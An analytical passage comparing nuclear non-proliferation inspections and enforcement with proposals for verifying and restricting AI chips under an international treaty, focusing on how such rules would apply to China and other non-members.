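Nuclear inspectors have faced states that declare only part of what they have. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a secret uranium enrichment programme, which the earlier checks had missed because Iraq had not declared it.

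In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol in response. A state that adopts it gives the agency more information about its nuclear industry and lets inspectors into places where it has declared no nuclear material. For chips, the equivalent would be a right to visit any building that might hold undeclared accelerators. Inspectors would still need to know which building to visit, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An inspection can then confirm or refute a suspicion that no government could prove from intelligence alone.

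Inspection rights apply only to states that accept them, and even members may not use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state can't refuse. No member has ever demanded one, according to Scher.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. Each accepts IAEA inspections at particular facilities, often because a foreign supplier made them a condition of providing equipment or fuel. Those inspections can show that the supplied reactor is not helping a weapons programme, but they don't cover the facilities where the weapons material is made. A similar deal for chips could let inspectors follow foreign memory into a few named Chinese data centres, but they would learn nothing about Ascend chips that use Chinese memory.

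A state outside a treaty can also accept full inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for Taiwan's chip factories. The nuclear arrangement works because Taiwan wants to be covered, so it is not a reason to expect China to accept inspections.

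Chips are easier to verify than nuclear material in some respects. They are separate objects that can carry unique numbers, and a hidden stock loses most of its value in a few years as better chips appear, while hidden uranium stays usable for decades. But uranium and plutonium give off radiation and leave traces that inspectors can sample. A chip in a warehouse produces no such signals, and a running chip gives off heat like any other computer. Civilian data centres are also far more numerous than enrichment plants, so a secret one is harder to find.

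### Enforcing the rules on a state that refuses

The draft treaty treats outsiders more strictly than the NPT does. Only members could own or make AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Non-members would normally get no AI chips or machines for making them, and other chips made on a 28-nanometre process or finer would need authorisation. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

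These rules could be effective against a state without its own chip industry. It would have only the chips it already owned, which would soon be outdated. Under the draft, it could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor their use, and the coalition could end that access.

If China joined, the rule on untracked factories would also give it a strong reason to let inspectors in. At Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents, China would lose about 220,000 of them in a three-month dispute over inspections at SMIC.

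If China stayed out, nobody could apply that rule to SMIC. The coalition could refuse to sell China chips and chipmaking machines, but the United States already restricts both. A ban on ordinary advanced chips would be new, and would hurt Chinese phone and computer makers and their foreign suppliers. The draft also mentions sanctions and visa bans, followed by unspecified action to disrupt a project. Baker and colleagues include cyber and physical attacks among the possible responses to serious violations, though they hope the threat would be enough. Beijing might well doubt that threat, because attacking a fab or data centre in a nuclear-armed state would risk a war.

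Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could, in the worst case, halt all production of AI chips because so few companies can make the necessary parts. They consider technical feasibility but not sovereignty, and halting production at SMIC would require China's consent or force.

Scher and colleagues make the United States and China the first members of their treaty's governing council, each with a veto, and expect the two together to bring in or contain everyone else. They don't design the treaty for a Chinese refusal. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they say the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist. Its enforcement rules are therefore plausible for third countries but largely ineffective against China, the most important outside producer.

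Verifiers would learn little from a refusal by a state outside the agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that when a party to an agreement refuses to cooperate with inspectors, others can presume that it is breaking the rules, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A state that never signed is not bound by those rules, and it could have many reasons to keep foreigners out of its fabs, such as protecting trade secrets.
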